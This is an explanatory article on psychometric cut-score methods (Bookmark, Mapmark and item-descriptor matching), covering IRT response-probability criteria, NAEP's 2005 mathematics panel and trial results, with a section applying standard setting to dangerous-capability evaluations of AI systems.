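# Mapmark and item-descriptor matching: two ways to set cut scores, and how they fit dangerous-capability tests of AI

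## What is an ordered item booklet, and what do the two alternatives change?

A cut score is the point on a test's scale where one performance level ends and the next begins. The pass mark on a driving theory test is a cut score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what US schoolchildren know, reports results as Basic, Proficient or Advanced, so it needs three cut scores, one for entry to each level. Mapmark and item-descriptor matching are two methods for choosing cut scores. In both, a panel of experts works through an ordered item booklet, which is a copy of the test with its questions (called items) arranged one to a page from easiest to hardest. The Bookmark method, which is older and much more widely used, made the booklet familiar, and the two alternatives are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

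### Cut scores and the people who set them

Nothing in a test determines where its cut scores belong. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, say there is no "true" cut score for even a perfect panel to find. Equally experienced and well-trained panel members, called judges, will disagree, and the cut score combines their opinions. The judges rarely make the final decision. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) explains that a panel recommends a cut score, and a body with the authority to decide, such as a state board of education or a medical board, accepts, adjusts or rejects it.

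Judges start from level descriptors, which describe in writing what examinees at each level know and can do. Under NAEP's descriptors for fourth-grade reading, a Basic reader should be able to grasp the overall meaning of a text and make simple inferences. A Proficient reader should also be able to draw conclusions from it, and an Advanced reader should be able to judge it critically and notice how its author uses literary devices. Judges then set cut scores, which express these standards as numbers.

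A cut score has to separate the weakest Proficient reader from the strongest Basic one, so judges think about a borderline examinee, someone who only just belongs in the level, rather than a typical one. The idea goes back at least to Leo Nedelsky, who in 1954 had judges imagine the "F-D student", on the border between a failing grade and a bare pass.

Wherever the panel sets the cut score, it will misclassify some examinees. Raising the cut score passes fewer people who deserve to fail but fails more who deserve to pass, and lowering it does the reverse. Zieky and Perie note that for an airline pilot's licence, passing the wrong person is clearly the worse error. For most school tests, they think the choice depends on values.

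### The Bookmark task

Before Bookmark, judges usually used the Angoff method, estimating for each item what percentage of borderline examinees would answer correctly. A test with three cut scores requires three estimates per item. Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, reports that critics considered this nearly impossible to do well, and that judges tend to overestimate performance on hard items and underestimate it on easy ones. Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996 to spare judges most of that work. The organisers use real test results to order the items by difficulty, and each judge only has to mark a place in that order. Within about a decade, 31 US states had adopted the method.

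Cizek and colleagues reproduce page 35 of a booklet from a high-school reading test. The page shows a multiple-choice question about a passage on Yellowstone, with an asterisk beside the right answer. It also gives the question's position in the original test (22) and the ability an examinee needs for a 0.67 chance of getting it right (1.725). Questions with written answers appear more than once. A three-point question appears three times, because earning all three points is harder than earning one.

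The invented booklet below has six pages. The last two columns hold numbers that the next part of this section explains.

| Page | Item | Content | Difficulty, b | Location at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a value off a bar chart | Data | -1.40 | -0.69 |
| 2 | Find the perimeter of a rectangle | Geometry | -0.60 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Solve a one-step equation | Algebra | -0.50 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Find the median of eleven numbers | Data | 0.90 | 1.61 |
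| 5 | Solve a pair of linear equations | Algebra | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 6 | Find an angle in a polygon | Geometry | 1.70 | 2.41 |

A judge pictures a student who is only just Proficient and asks on each page whether this student would have at least a 0.67 chance of answering correctly. She answers yes on pages 1, 2 and 3 and no on page 4, so she places her bookmark right after page 3, the last item that the borderline student should have mastered. Her cut score is the location of the item on page 3, which is 0.21.

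Panels normally place their bookmarks in three rounds. In the procedure Lin describes, judges start in groups of five to seven, discuss what each item measures and why it is harder than the one before, and then place their first bookmarks independently. In the second round, they see where the others in their group placed their bookmarks, debate the items in between, and place their own again. Before the third round, the organisers tell them what share of real examinees would fall into each level. The median of the final bookmarks becomes the panel's recommendation.

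### From a bookmark to a number

The locations come from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that put examinees' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. The simplest member, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the chance that an examinee of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b:

P = 1/(1 + exp(-(θ - b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. An examinee one unit above the item (the unit is the logit) has a chance of 0.73, and two units above it, 0.88. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so somebody has to decide what chance of success counts as mastery. That choice is the response probability criterion, or RP. Setting P equal to RP and solving for θ gives the item's mapped location:

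θ = b + ln(RP/(1 - RP))

For RP = 0.67 the second term is ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.71, so every item sits 0.71 logits above its difficulty. In *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* (Feseker, Gnambs and Artelt, 2021), eleven German judges considered whether a person with low reading proficiency would have a 67% chance of answering each item correctly. The researchers then applied the formula by adding 0.701 to the difficulty of the item the panel had settled on. For ninth-graders the resulting cut score was -2.11 logits, and about 5% of a sample of 13,897 students fell below it.

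The cut score is the total score expected at the ability level of the bookmarked page, so a bookmark on page 6 does not mean that six points are enough. Cizek and colleagues give the example of a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds, on which twelve judges placed bookmarks to mark the bottom of the lowest level. Seven chose page 6, three chose page 5 and two chose page 2. The average ability at those pages was about -1.6, and an examinee of that ability can expect to score roughly 15 points. That is more than six because the examinee also has some chance of success on each of the 44 later pages, and those small chances add up.

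On the same test, page 6 maps to -1.517 and page 5 to -1.492, so the judges who went one page further were asking for slightly less ability. This cannot happen under the one-parameter model, because every item moves up by the same amount. But many testing programmes use a model in which items also differ in discrimination, a, which measures how steeply the chance of success climbs with ability. The amount added to an item's difficulty is then ln(RP/(1 - RP))/(1.7a), which is larger for items that discriminate poorly, so two neighbouring items can change places. The effect on the order is usually small. Lin cites a comparison of criteria of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 in which the orders correlated at 0.93 to 0.99.

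The choice of RP has a sizeable effect on the cut score. If the judge in the invented example leaves her bookmark after page 3, her cut score is -0.50 at RP = 0.50, 0.21 at 0.67 and 0.89 at 0.80. In principle, she should move the bookmark towards the front as RP rises, because a stricter definition of mastery means that the borderline examinee has mastered fewer items. *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* reports that judges fail to make this adjustment, which suggests that they are not doing the task the method assumes.

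Defenders of 0.67 have replied with Huynh's mathematical argument that, once guessing is set aside, a correct answer carries the most information about an examinee whose chance of success is 2/3. The same critique argues that the formula behind this result is wrong and that, in the relevant model, a correct answer is no more informative than an incorrect one. That leaves a practical argument from Schulz and Mitzel, who supposed in *The Mapmark Standard Setting Method* that judges would find a simple fraction such as one half or two thirds easier to work with. This is a sensible reason for a convention, but it does not make 0.67 the right value, and any cut score from a booklet depends partly on the value chosen.

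### What judges cannot see in the booklet

Turning a page feels like taking one step, however far apart the two items are on the scale. In the example, moving the bookmark from page 2 to page 3 raises the cut score by 0.10 logits, and moving it from page 3 to page 4 raises it by 1.40. Real booklets are uneven too. *Matching the Judgmental Task With Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*, by Ferrara, Perie and Johnson, gives an illustrative item list in which pages 3 and 4 lie 14 scale points apart, while pages 40 to 44 all share one location. Bookmark judges usually get a table of locations with the booklet, but Schulz and Mitzel observe that the differences "can easily be ignored" when they are only figures in a column.

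A wide gap also leaves a range of possible cut scores. Anyone with an ability from 0.21 up to just below 1.61 has mastered pages 1 to 3 of the example and nothing further, so every cut score in that range fits the judge's decision equally well. The Bookmark rule picks the lowest. This may partly explain why Bookmark cut scores came out lower than the judges had intended in some of the research that Ferrara and colleagues cite. Where in the gap the cut score falls can matter a great deal in a short booklet, but it hardly matters in a long one with closely spaced items.

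It is also hard to follow one content area through the booklet. The first six pages of the list from Ferrara and colleagues cover data, number systems, measurement, geometry, data again and algebra. A judge who wants to know how geometry gets harder has to pick out the geometry items and remember them.

Judges also often dispute the order of the items. A judge who believes that the item on page 20 is easier than the one on page 15 has no good place to put a single bookmark. Judges may disagree with the order because they teach a different curriculum from the one most examinees followed, or because they misjudge what examinees find hard. When Alaska set cut scores for its high-school graduation exam, 15% of the judges disagreed with the order at least somewhat and another 14% were neutral. The standard remedy is discussion, but in at least one study that Lin reviews, it did not resolve the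 disagreement.

Some of these disputes may be about importance rather than difficulty. The booklet has only one ordering, by difficulty, so judges cannot use it to mark an item as more important than its neighbours. Lin's example is mathematical problem-solving, which may matter more than recall but is harder, so it tends to fall after the bookmark and is left out of what the level requires. The single ordering also depends on the IRT model's assumption that one underlying ability accounts for performance on all the items.

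### What Mapmark and item-descriptor matching change

Because both methods answer complaints about the booklet, a reader might expect them to do away with it. In their original forms neither does.

Mapmark keeps the ordered item booklet and adds an item map and a second kind of judgement. ACT, a US testing company, developed the method for the board that sets NAEP's levels. Mitzel, who co-wrote the paper describing Mapmark, was one of the three people who introduced Bookmark. Judges still go through the booklet and discuss what each item requires, but they also have the item map, a chart that places every item at its location on the scale, so a gap of 1.40 logits looks fourteen times as wide as a gap of 0.10. Each content area has its own column, so judges can read the geometry items, for example, from bottom to top. The second kind of judgement is about domain scores, the percentage of points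 an examinee at a given ability should earn on a group of related items. Schulz and Mitzel wanted this because a single item is weak evidence of a skill. A judge may think that a cut score guarantees a skill merely because one item that requires it lies below the cut.

Item-descriptor matching keeps the booklet but changes the question judges answer. Instead of judging whether a borderline examinee would probably succeed on an item, they work out what knowledge and skills it requires and write down which level descriptor fits it best. Ferrara and colleagues argue that this is closer to what teachers and other subject experts already know how to do, and that people are poor at estimating probabilities. It also makes disputes over the order of items easier to handle. Judges can leave a single "Basic" in a run of "Proficient" matches as a probable anomaly, and the cut score goes in the threshold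 region, the stretch where items don't consistently match either of two adjacent descriptors.

Ferrara and colleagues also give their judges an "item map", but it is a table with one row per page and the location printed as a number, so it does not show distance as Mapmark's chart does. Their judges never hear about the response probability criterion, but whoever prepares the booklet still has to choose one to locate the items. Under the one-parameter model, changing it from 0.50 to 0.67 raises the final cut score by the same 0.71 logits as before.

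### Why a panel might set a cut score for an AI system

Developers of the most capable AI systems test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. Evaluators test for these abilities with sets of tasks called task suites. A suite may contain questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, hacking exercises in which the system must retrieve a hidden "flag", or research-engineering problems. Many developers have also published capability thresholds, which describe levels of capability at which they require stronger safeguards.

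The threshold is written in words and the suite produces scores, so somebody has to decide which score means that a system has reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, counts this among the hardest parts of assessment. It describes several methods: comparing the system with human experts, examining what happened when people rehearsed a threat scenario with the system's help, and, where direct evidence is limited, relying on specialists' judgement and adding a safety margin.

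Standard setting organises that last kind of judgement so that outsiders can inspect it and another panel can repeat it. Its terms apply fairly easily to AI testing: the tasks are the items, the AI system is the examinee, and the wording of the capability threshold is the level descriptor. The two errors also apply, but they are not equally serious. A cut score that is too low leads to unnecessary further testing or safeguards, and one that is too high misses a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum treats a missed capability as the more serious error and notes that developers may therefore send more systems for further assessment than need it.

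## How does Mapmark arrive at a cut score?

In the first of Mapmark's four rounds, judges set a bookmark. From the second round on, they pick a cut score directly from the test's scale. They use a chart that shows what share of the points a student at each ability level is expected to earn in each of sixteen content areas. Most of the method's new steps involve building this chart and teaching judges to read it.

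ACT developed Mapmark for NAEP's 2005 mathematics test for twelfth-graders. According to NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, the test had changed so much that it needed a new scale, so the governing board had to set new cut scores. NAEP's earlier cut scores came from a modified Angoff method, which, according to *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (Beaton, Linn and Bohrnstedt, 2012), had been heavily criticized.

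### Why a single item is weak evidence

NAEP's staff had long explained scores by pointing to items. Beaton and colleagues recall that in the 1980s the staff chose five points on the scale, from 150 to 350, and described what students at one point could do that most students at the next lower point could not. They illustrated these descriptions with sample items. In 1991 R. A. Forsyth objected to this use of NAEP's scales, arguing that one item cannot reliably support a claim about any skill broader than the item. For example, a student who finds the missing angle in one polygon may fail at most other problems about angles.

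The objection applies to the Bookmark method too, and one four-point data question on the 2005 test shows how little a single location proves. On the item map that Schulz and Mitzel published, its first two points lie at about 43 and 52, its third at about 91 and its fourth above 151, where the map ends. The panel's first cut score for Proficient was 72. A borderline Proficient student has therefore mastered the first half of this question and not the second, and nobody could say from the question alone whether the student "can analyse data". (ACT disguised the scale in the published paper because the real cut scores were still confidential, so these numbers are not NAEP scores.)

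ACT responded by giving judges results for groups of items. At first, it planned to include these results only if its research showed that judges could cope with them. By September 2004 they were part of the design. *Map-mark Standard Setting* (Schulz, 2004), the abstract of a talk in Chicago, described the method as Bookmark plus item maps and domain scores.

### How ACT built the domains

The mathematics test already had four content areas: number, measurement and geometry, data analysis, and algebra. ACT could have reported a score for each, but the four were similar in difficulty, so a student at the bottom of Proficient would earn roughly the same percentage in all of them. That gives judges little to consider. They need narrower groups of items, including some that a borderline student has mastered and some that the student hasn't.

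ACT had a model for this in *A Domain-level Approach to Describing Growth in Achievement* (Schulz, Lee and Mullen, 2005), which divided NAEP's eighth-grade mathematics items into domains with an expected order of difficulty. Teachers could sort the items into these domains reliably. Schulz and colleagues could then describe the lower edge of each level by which domains students at that edge had and had not mastered.

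For the twelfth-grade test, ACT defined 23 teacher domains, each with a title, a short description in ordinary language and a few sample items. The "Angles" domain, for instance, covers measuring angles and calculating them from known facts, such as the sum of the angles in a triangle. In one sample item, two angles add up to 90 degrees and the student must find the angle between their bisectors (45 degrees).

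ACT then merged the 23 teacher domains into 16 score domains, each containing at most two teacher domains. Two teacher domains could share a score domain if they came from the same content area and were about equally hard, even if their subject matter differed. For example, ACT combined "Angles" with "Perimeter, Area, and Volume". Judges read about the teacher domains to learn what the items test, but the percentages they see are for score domains.

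ACT described how it built domains more fully in its next NAEP project, on economics. ACT's *Developing Achievement Levels on the 2006 National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2007) lists four aims: each domain should have a clear definition, its items should visibly belong together, it should contain more than one item, and the domains should differ in difficulty. ACT considered the difference in difficulty helpful but not essential.

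Four economics experts rated 105 detailed statements of content, and then all 186 test items, by when students master them, from 1 for very early in a course to 5 for late. ACT compared the ratings with how hard students had found the items. Across the 26 broader topics that group the statements, timing and difficulty correlated at 0.66. The topic of entrepreneurs had a timing rating of 1.5 and an average item location of 230, while fiscal and monetary policy had 4.3 and 317. Where this pattern holds, a rise in domain scores describes a student's progress through a course. One exception was the topic of how societies allocate resources. The experts placed it near the start of a course, at 1.8, but its items averaged 279, about as hard as those in a topic rated 3.6.

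The experts and a smaller ACT team next combined topics and moved items between domains. To check the result, five teachers and two members of the public sorted 132 items into piles using only the domain definitions, with no information about difficulty. ACT had decided beforehand that a majority of sorters should agree on at least two thirds of the items. A majority agreed on 94%, compared with 88% in a similar study for mathematics. The sorters' choice matched the ACT team's for 89% of the economics items and 79% of the mathematics items. This agreement is good, but about one in five mathematics items could reasonably have gone into another domain, and each move changes two domain scores.

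The economics experts also advised ACT that merging domains of similar difficulty was not useful. ACT dropped the score domains for that subject and showed judges a percentage for each of 22 teacher domains.

### The domain score

Schulz and Mitzel describe the domain score in words, which amount to this formula:

D(θ) = 100 × Σ E_i(θ) / Σ m_i

Both sums run over the items in the domain. Item i is worth m_i points, and E_i(θ) is the expected score on it for a student of ability θ. For a one-point item, the expected score is the chance of success from the IRT model. For an item worth several points, it is the sum of each possible score times its probability. A student with a 0.3 chance of earning exactly one point, 0.2 of earning two and 0.1 of earning three has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1 point.

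The six-page booklet from the previous section has two data items, with difficulties of -1.40 and 0.90. A student at the judge's cut score of 0.21 has a 0.83 chance of answering the easier one correctly and a 0.33 chance on the harder one. The student's expected score is therefore 1.17 points out of 2, which gives a domain score of 58%. The same calculation gives 49% for algebra and 44% for geometry.

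These figures help with the wide gap after page 3, where the Bookmark rule sets the cut score at the lowest value, 0.21. At the top of the gap, just below 1.61, the domain scores are 81% for data, 77% for algebra and 69% for geometry. A judge may well have a view on whether a barely Proficient student should earn half of the algebra points or three quarters of them, and can use that view to choose a cut score inside the gap.

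A domain score is an average, though, so a student can reach a cut score with a domain score of 49% in algebra without earning 49% in algebra. One student may reach it with strong algebra and weak geometry, and another with weak algebra and strong geometry.

### The maps and the chart

Mapmark judges handle a lot of paper, and three of the documents are particular to the method.

The primary item map shows the whole test on one sheet, with a block for each content area. Each row covers three scale points, and each item appears as a short code. For example, "P6_2" marks the second point on a written-answer question and sits nine rows above "P6_1", which marks the first. Judges tick off the codes as they work through the ordered item booklet.

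Each content area also has a domain item map, with a column for each teacher domain and the easiest domain on the left. The foot of each column shows the domain scores for the panel's current cut scores. On the data analysis map, students at the lower edges of Basic, Proficient and Advanced are expected to earn 70%, 88% and 96% of the points for common data displays such as simple graphs. For abstract reasoning, the figures are 6%, 16% and 47%. The items in any one column are spread over many rows, and the facilitators point this out because it illustrates Forsyth's objection that the difficulty of one item is a poor guide to the difficulty of the skill.

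Judges use the domain score chart to choose a cut score. The chart has a row for each value on the scale and a column for each of the 16 score domains, with a domain score in each cell. ACT prepares a separate chart for each level, running from ten points below the judges' lowest cut score to ten points above their highest.

### Round 1: the items and a bookmark

Thirty-one judges met for four days in St. Louis in November 2004. ACT aimed for a panel of 55% teachers, 15% other educators and 30% members of the general public. It split the judges into two groups, seated them at tables of five or six, and gave each group about 60% of the items, with some items going to both groups.

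The judges spent nine hours on the items before setting any cut score. The whole panel started with questions that had written answers, working out together what extra knowledge or skill a student needs to earn each additional point. The judges continued this work at their tables. Each judge then went through the entire ordered item booklet alone, noting what each item required that easier items on similar content did not, and the judges compared notes at their tables afterwards.

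The facilitators then presented the level descriptors, and each table invented a task that a student at each level should be able to do. Judges placed their bookmarks only after this, first for Proficient, then Basic, then Advanced. They followed the usual bookmark procedure, with a response probability criterion of 0.67, except that when they reached an item that seemed too hard for the borderline student, they had to read on and check whether any later items were still within reach. The facilitators told judges that the bookmark could go anywhere between the last item they were sure was within reach and the first they were sure was not. This range gives some leeway to judges who disagree with the order of the items.

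A computer program turned each bookmarked page into a scale value and found the median for each level.

### Round 2: two tasks with domains

Judges began the second round by drawing the three medians as lines across their item maps, where they had already circled the items they bookmarked. ACT also told them the panel's highest and lowest cut scores, but not how the other judges' cut scores were distributed, because it wanted them to think about what a cut score meant for students. A judge who sees that she is one of only two people above some value may change her cut score for that reason alone.

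The round has two domain tasks. In the first, judges go through the items in their set one domain at a time and respond to the statement "I see how this item is like other items in its domain" with yes, no or not sure. Their answers don't affect the cut score calculation. The task is meant to help judges understand the percentages, since a judge who has just read the probability items knows what earning 63% of the points on them involves. The facilitators also warn that these items are only a sample of those that could have gone into the domain, so the domain score is somewhat unreliable.

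For the second task, judges receive a form with the 16 domain scores at the panel's median. Beside each score, they tick whether a borderline student's score should be lower, is OK or should be higher. They do this for each level, using that level's descriptor.

Schulz and Mitzel acknowledge that this resembles the Angoff method, because judges again consider what percentage a borderline student should get. The task is lighter because judges make 16 judgements per level instead of one for every item, and they react to a printed number instead of producing one. The drawback is that all judges start from the same printed numbers, which come from the panel's own first attempt, and a judge with no firm opinion can easily tick "OK" for every one.

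Judges then use the domain score chart to choose a scale value. The table below shows four rows from the published chart for Proficient as columns. The judge at 81, A1201, was a member of the general public.

| Score domain | Lowest judge (55) | Median (72) | A1201 (81) | Highest judge (88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | | | | |
| Basic operations | 81% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Choosing the correct operation | 61% | 81% | 89% | 93% |
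| Place value and notation | 44% | 69% | 83% | 90% |
| Multistep problems | 20% | 45% | 63% | 73% |
| **Measurement and geometry** | | | | |
| Basic measurement | 66% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Symmetry and proportion; identifying objects | 57% | 77% | 85% | 89% |
| Angles; perimeter, area and volume | 39% | 61% | 75% | 83% |
| Coordinates; triangles | 24% | 41% | 57% | 68% |
| Geometric relationships | 3% | 8% | 21% | 40% |
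| **Data analysis** | | | | |
| Common data displays | 74% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Elementary probability and sampling | 40% | 63% | 74% | 80% |
| Central tendency; advanced displays | 23% | 44% | 59% | 68% |
| Abstract reasoning | 7% | 16% | 27% | 36% |
| **Algebra** | | | | |
| Tables and graphs; equations and inequalities | 49% | 73% | 84% | 89% |
| Systems of equations; slopes and rates | 29% | 49% | 66% | 77% |
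| Creating expressions; advanced functions | 21% | 37% | 53% | 63% |

Suppose a judge ticked "higher" for multistep problems because an expected score of 45% seemed too low for a Proficient student. Moving the cut score from 72 to 81 raises the expected score on multistep problems to 63%. It also raises abstract reasoning in data analysis from 16% to 27%, but basic operations only from 90% to 93%. A borderline student earns at least 67% of the points in seven of the 16 domains at 72, and in nine at 81. The item map shows about twenty items between 72 and 81, and a judge reading them one at a time would have trouble seeing these changes.

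A judge with a definite figure in mind can use the chart to find a specific row. For example, if she thinks a borderline student should earn 60% on multistep problems, she will find 59% in the row for 79 and 61% in the row for 80.

### When domains pull in different directions

A judge whose ticks are all in the "higher" column knows which way to move. Most judges can expect ticks in more than one column, and the facilitators spent most of their instruction time on that case.

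A judge might want 60% on multistep problems but think that 63% is too much to ask on elementary probability, and prefer 55%. A cut score of about 80 would match her view on multistep problems, but the expected score on probability there is 73%. A cut score of 66 would match her view on probability, but the expected score on multistep problems there is 36%. No row of the chart gives her both, because the IRT model places students on a single scale of ability, so all 16 domain scores rise together in a fixed relation. Her opinion is coherent if she believes that Proficient students ought to be better at multistep problems and worse at probability than real students of their ability, but she can't express it by choosing a cut score.

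ACT left the compromise to each judge, but advised judges to look in the level descriptor for the domains that matter most and consider what scores would be acceptable there. Judges can't do this with the Bookmark booklet.

The rest of the advice was statistical. Other things being equal, judges should give less weight to a domain with few items, because its score is less reliable, and to a domain with a very high or very low score. They should concentrate on domain scores near 67%, or wherever the domain score changes most as the cut score moves. In the table, raising the cut score from 72 to 81 adds 3 points to basic operations and 18 to multistep problems, so a firm opinion about basic operations hardly narrows the choice. Scores near 67% are roughly where change is fastest. In the usual model for multiple-choice items, if a pure guesser gets an item right a quarter of the time, the chance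 of success rises most steeply with ability at 62.5%.

This advice can conflict with the level descriptor. If a descriptor puts great weight on abstract reasoning, a judge has reason to attend to that column even though there is a statistical reason to discount its 16%. ACT gave no rule for such cases. A judge who was unsure about domain scores in general could keep the value from her bookmark.

### Rounds 3 and 4: discussion and consequences

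Judges chose their second-round cut scores independently and explained them in the third round. Each judge received a new item map and chart marked with the new median and range. For each level, judges also flagged the pages of the ordered item booklet that held the easiest and the hardest item between the lowest and highest cut scores.

In a presentation to the whole panel, the facilitators went back over some likely misunderstandings. A judge who pictured a typical student in the middle of a level, instead of a borderline one, would set the cut score too high. At the first set of medians, a student at the bottom of Proficient could expect to score 45% on multistep problems, while one about to enter Advanced could expect almost 82%. The facilitators also explained that a domain score as low as 20% can still reflect some skill, because the weakest students score lower than that. They reminded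 judges not to worry about which side of the cut score any single item fell on.

For about 90 minutes, judges in each group took turns explaining how they had placed their bookmarks, how they had picked a value in the second round and what they planned to rely on next. ACT encouraged them to learn from one another without pressing anyone to agree. This approach was based on the idea, popularised by James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, that a group's combined judgement is best when its members think independently.

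Each judge then independently chose a new scale value and checked it against the booklet and the chart. With the booklet, she considered whether a borderline student should have mastered every item at or below that value, and with the chart, whether the domain scores in that value's row were acceptable. The order is reversed in the Bookmark task, where the judge picks a page and the scale value follows from it.

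In the fourth round, judges saw what percentage of the country's twelfth-graders would fall into each level at the current medians. They discussed whether the figures surprised them and how much allowance to make for students who had not tried hard or had run out of time. The facilitators told them that the level descriptors still took priority over what students could do. Each judge then chose a final value for each level, and ACT reported the medians to the governing board. Afterwards, judges could say on a questionnaire whether they endorsed each median or would have preferred another.

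### Domain scores and the response probability criterion

The response probability criterion, the chance of success that counts as mastery, affects where every item lies on the map but is not part of the formula for a domain score. *NAEP Achievement Levels* (Ward, Loomis and Peterson, 2006), a presentation by the governing board and ACT, gives an example with cut scores of 262 for Basic, 299 for Proficient and 333 for Advanced. An item about extending a pattern lies at 299 if the criterion is 80%, at 277 if it is 65% and at 258 if it is 50%, so the same item counts as Proficient, Basic or below Basic. The domain score for a student at 299, which is the percentage of points that student should earn on a group of items, is the same in all three cases.

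Domain scores can therefore correct a bookmark cut score that the criterion has distorted. In the invented booklet, a bookmark left after page 3 gives cut scores of -0.50, 0.21 and 0.89 at criteria of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80. The domain scores for data at those cut scores are 45%, 58% and 70%. If the judge thinks a borderline student should earn about 58% of the data points, she will tick "higher" at the first cut score, "OK" at the second and "lower" at the third, and will end up near 0.21 each time.

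Schulz and Mitzel expected domain scores to reduce the effect of the criterion but not remove it, and parts of their procedure still depend on it. The criterion affects the first median, which determines the percentages on the form that judges react to. The organisers also circled domain scores of 67% on the chart, and in the third round they asked judges which domains a borderline student should have at 67% or above. They encouraged judges to consider any percentage from guessing level up to 100%, but conceded that a judge could simply compare each domain score with 67%. A different criterion, with different circles, would probably have led that judge to a different cut score.

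## What did the trials of Mapmark find?

In ACT's trials, domain scores brought cut scores closer together but did not eliminate the effect of the response probability criterion. At the full meeting in November 2004, the cut scores changed little after the first round, and the judges liked the method. It is harder to tell whether the cut scores were right. NAEP next needed cut scores for economics, and its governing board chose a version of Mapmark without domain scores.

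### Trials with two criteria

If domain scores correct for the criterion, judges who see them should lower cut scores that a booklet built at 0.67 has pushed up and raise those that one built at 0.50 has pushed down. Schulz and Mitzel report how cut scores changed after the first round in several studies from the same project:

| Study | Criterion | Change after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First field trial and a grade 8 study | 0.67 | Fell by 3 to 10 points |
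| Field trial at the lower criterion | 0.50 | Rose by 5 to 13 points |
| Pilot study, grade 12 | 0.67 | Basic and Proficient rose by a few points |
| November 2004 meeting, grade 12 | 0.67 | Rose by 0 to 2 points |

The first two rows fit the prediction, but the changes were too small to give "the same or even comparable cut scores" at the two criteria. Schulz and Mitzel thought domain scores could make up for a difference of about 0.1 in the criterion, but the criteria in these trials were 0.17 apart. Under the one-parameter model, raising the criterion from 0.50 to 0.60 moves every item up by 0.41 logits, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.67 moves them up by 0.71. By their estimate, domain scores would leave about two fifths of the effect in place. Organisers who use Mapmark still have to choose a criterion and defend it.

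In the last two rows, cut scores rose even though the criterion was 0.67. A simple explanation is that judges adjust the first cut score when it looks too high or too low to them, and the criterion is only one of the things that can make it look that way. The pilot panel's first cut scores for Basic and Proficient were lower than the November panel's, but they then rose and finished very close to where the November panel began. It is encouraging that two panels working on the same subject and grade arrived at nearly the same cut scores. But judges also talk to one another between rounds, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of that discussion from the effect of the domain scores.

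### How far the November panel moved

The next table sets the 31 judges' second-round ticks on the domain scores beside the later changes in the panel's median cut score.

| Level | Higher | OK | Lower | Change by round 2 | Change by round 3 | Change by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25% | 56% | 19% | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Proficient | 27% | 54% | 18% | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Advanced | 12% | 70% | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

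The cut score rose where "higher" ticks outnumbered "lower" ones, and did not change where the two were almost equal. Schulz and Mitzel call the later cut scores "logically related" to the ticks, but the relationship rests on three levels and very small movements. No median moved by as much as one three-point row of the item map, although individual judges' first-round cut scores for Proficient had ranged from 55 to 88.

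Schulz and Mitzel believe the cut scores stayed still because the judges were satisfied with the domain scores they saw, and the pilot panel's path supports this explanation. Anchoring, a pull towards the percentages printed on the form, would produce the same pattern. The field trials are evidence against anchoring as the full explanation, because their judges moved cut scores by up to 13 points from the same kind of starting point.

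In the fourth round, the judges learned how real students would fare. They were generally surprised and disappointed that so few reached each level, yet all three medians stayed the same. This fits the organisers' instruction to put the level descriptors first.

### What the judges thought of it

ACT gave the judges six questionnaires over the four days. Most questions used a five-point scale, on which ACT considers an average above 3.5 acceptable, 4.0 good and 4.5 very good. The judges' confidence in the cut scores rose from 3.28 after the first round to 4.43 after the fourth. Schulz and Mitzel note that confidence rose similarly in ACT's earlier NAEP panels, so the rise is not evidence for Mapmark in particular.

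A comparison with those earlier panels is more informative, since ACT had asked several of the same questions of judges who used modified Angoff methods for mathematics in 1992 and civics in 1998. Mapmark's average rating for effectiveness was 4.28, compared with 4.07 for the mathematics panel and 3.59 for the civics panel. For the chance to use one's best judgement, it was 4.57, compared with 4.46 and 4.11. The three panels gave nearly the same ratings for the clarity of instructions. ACT did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant, and the civics panel was judging a different subject.

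The domains made sense to most judges. When they considered whether each item was like the others in its domain, 93% of their answers were "yes". Teachers, who could be expected to find the task easiest, said yes to 96% of items, other educators to 91% and members of the general public to 89%. One member of the public said yes to only 62%. A domain score means less to a judge who can't see why a third of the items belong together.

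Judges were less sure about using the domains to set a cut score, though their ratings were still good. Their confidence in deciding whether a domain score should be higher or lower averaged 3.84, and their comfort with choosing a scale value instead of a bookmark averaged 3.90. At the end, they rated the ordered item booklet, which Mapmark took from the Bookmark method, the most helpful of their materials, at 4.76. The item maps and the domain scores also rated well, at 4.24 and 4.21. The judges had spent far longer with the booklet than with the domains.

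Of the 29 judges who completed the last questionnaire, 28 said they would definitely or probably sign a statement recommending the resulting levels. Support was lower when ACT asked about the cut scores separately. At each of the three levels, 23 of the 31 judges endorsed the cut score and eight preferred another value. At Basic, four of the eight wanted a higher cut score and four wanted a lower one. At Advanced, seven of the eight wanted a lower one.

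The procedure involves so much paper that it was fair to worry whether ordinary panels could carry it out, and these answers are good evidence that they can. They are poor evidence that the cut scores were right, because ACT designed the method, ran the meeting and collected the answers, and because people who have worked hard on something for four days tend to think well of it.

The governing board's cut scores got an outside review. Sireci, Hauger and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation of the standard setting on the 2005 grade 12 national assessment*, observed the meeting, reanalysed its data and compared the results with other information about twelfth-graders' mathematics in 2005. They found adequate evidence on how the panel had worked and on the consistency of its results. The comparison with outside information was "more equivocal". They concluded that, on balance, the process was sound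 and the standards were valid for reporting NAEP results. This review is the strongest support for Mapmark, but its evidence was weakest in the comparison with outside data, the part that comes closest to testing the cut scores themselves.

### Gaps in the booklet and differences between methods

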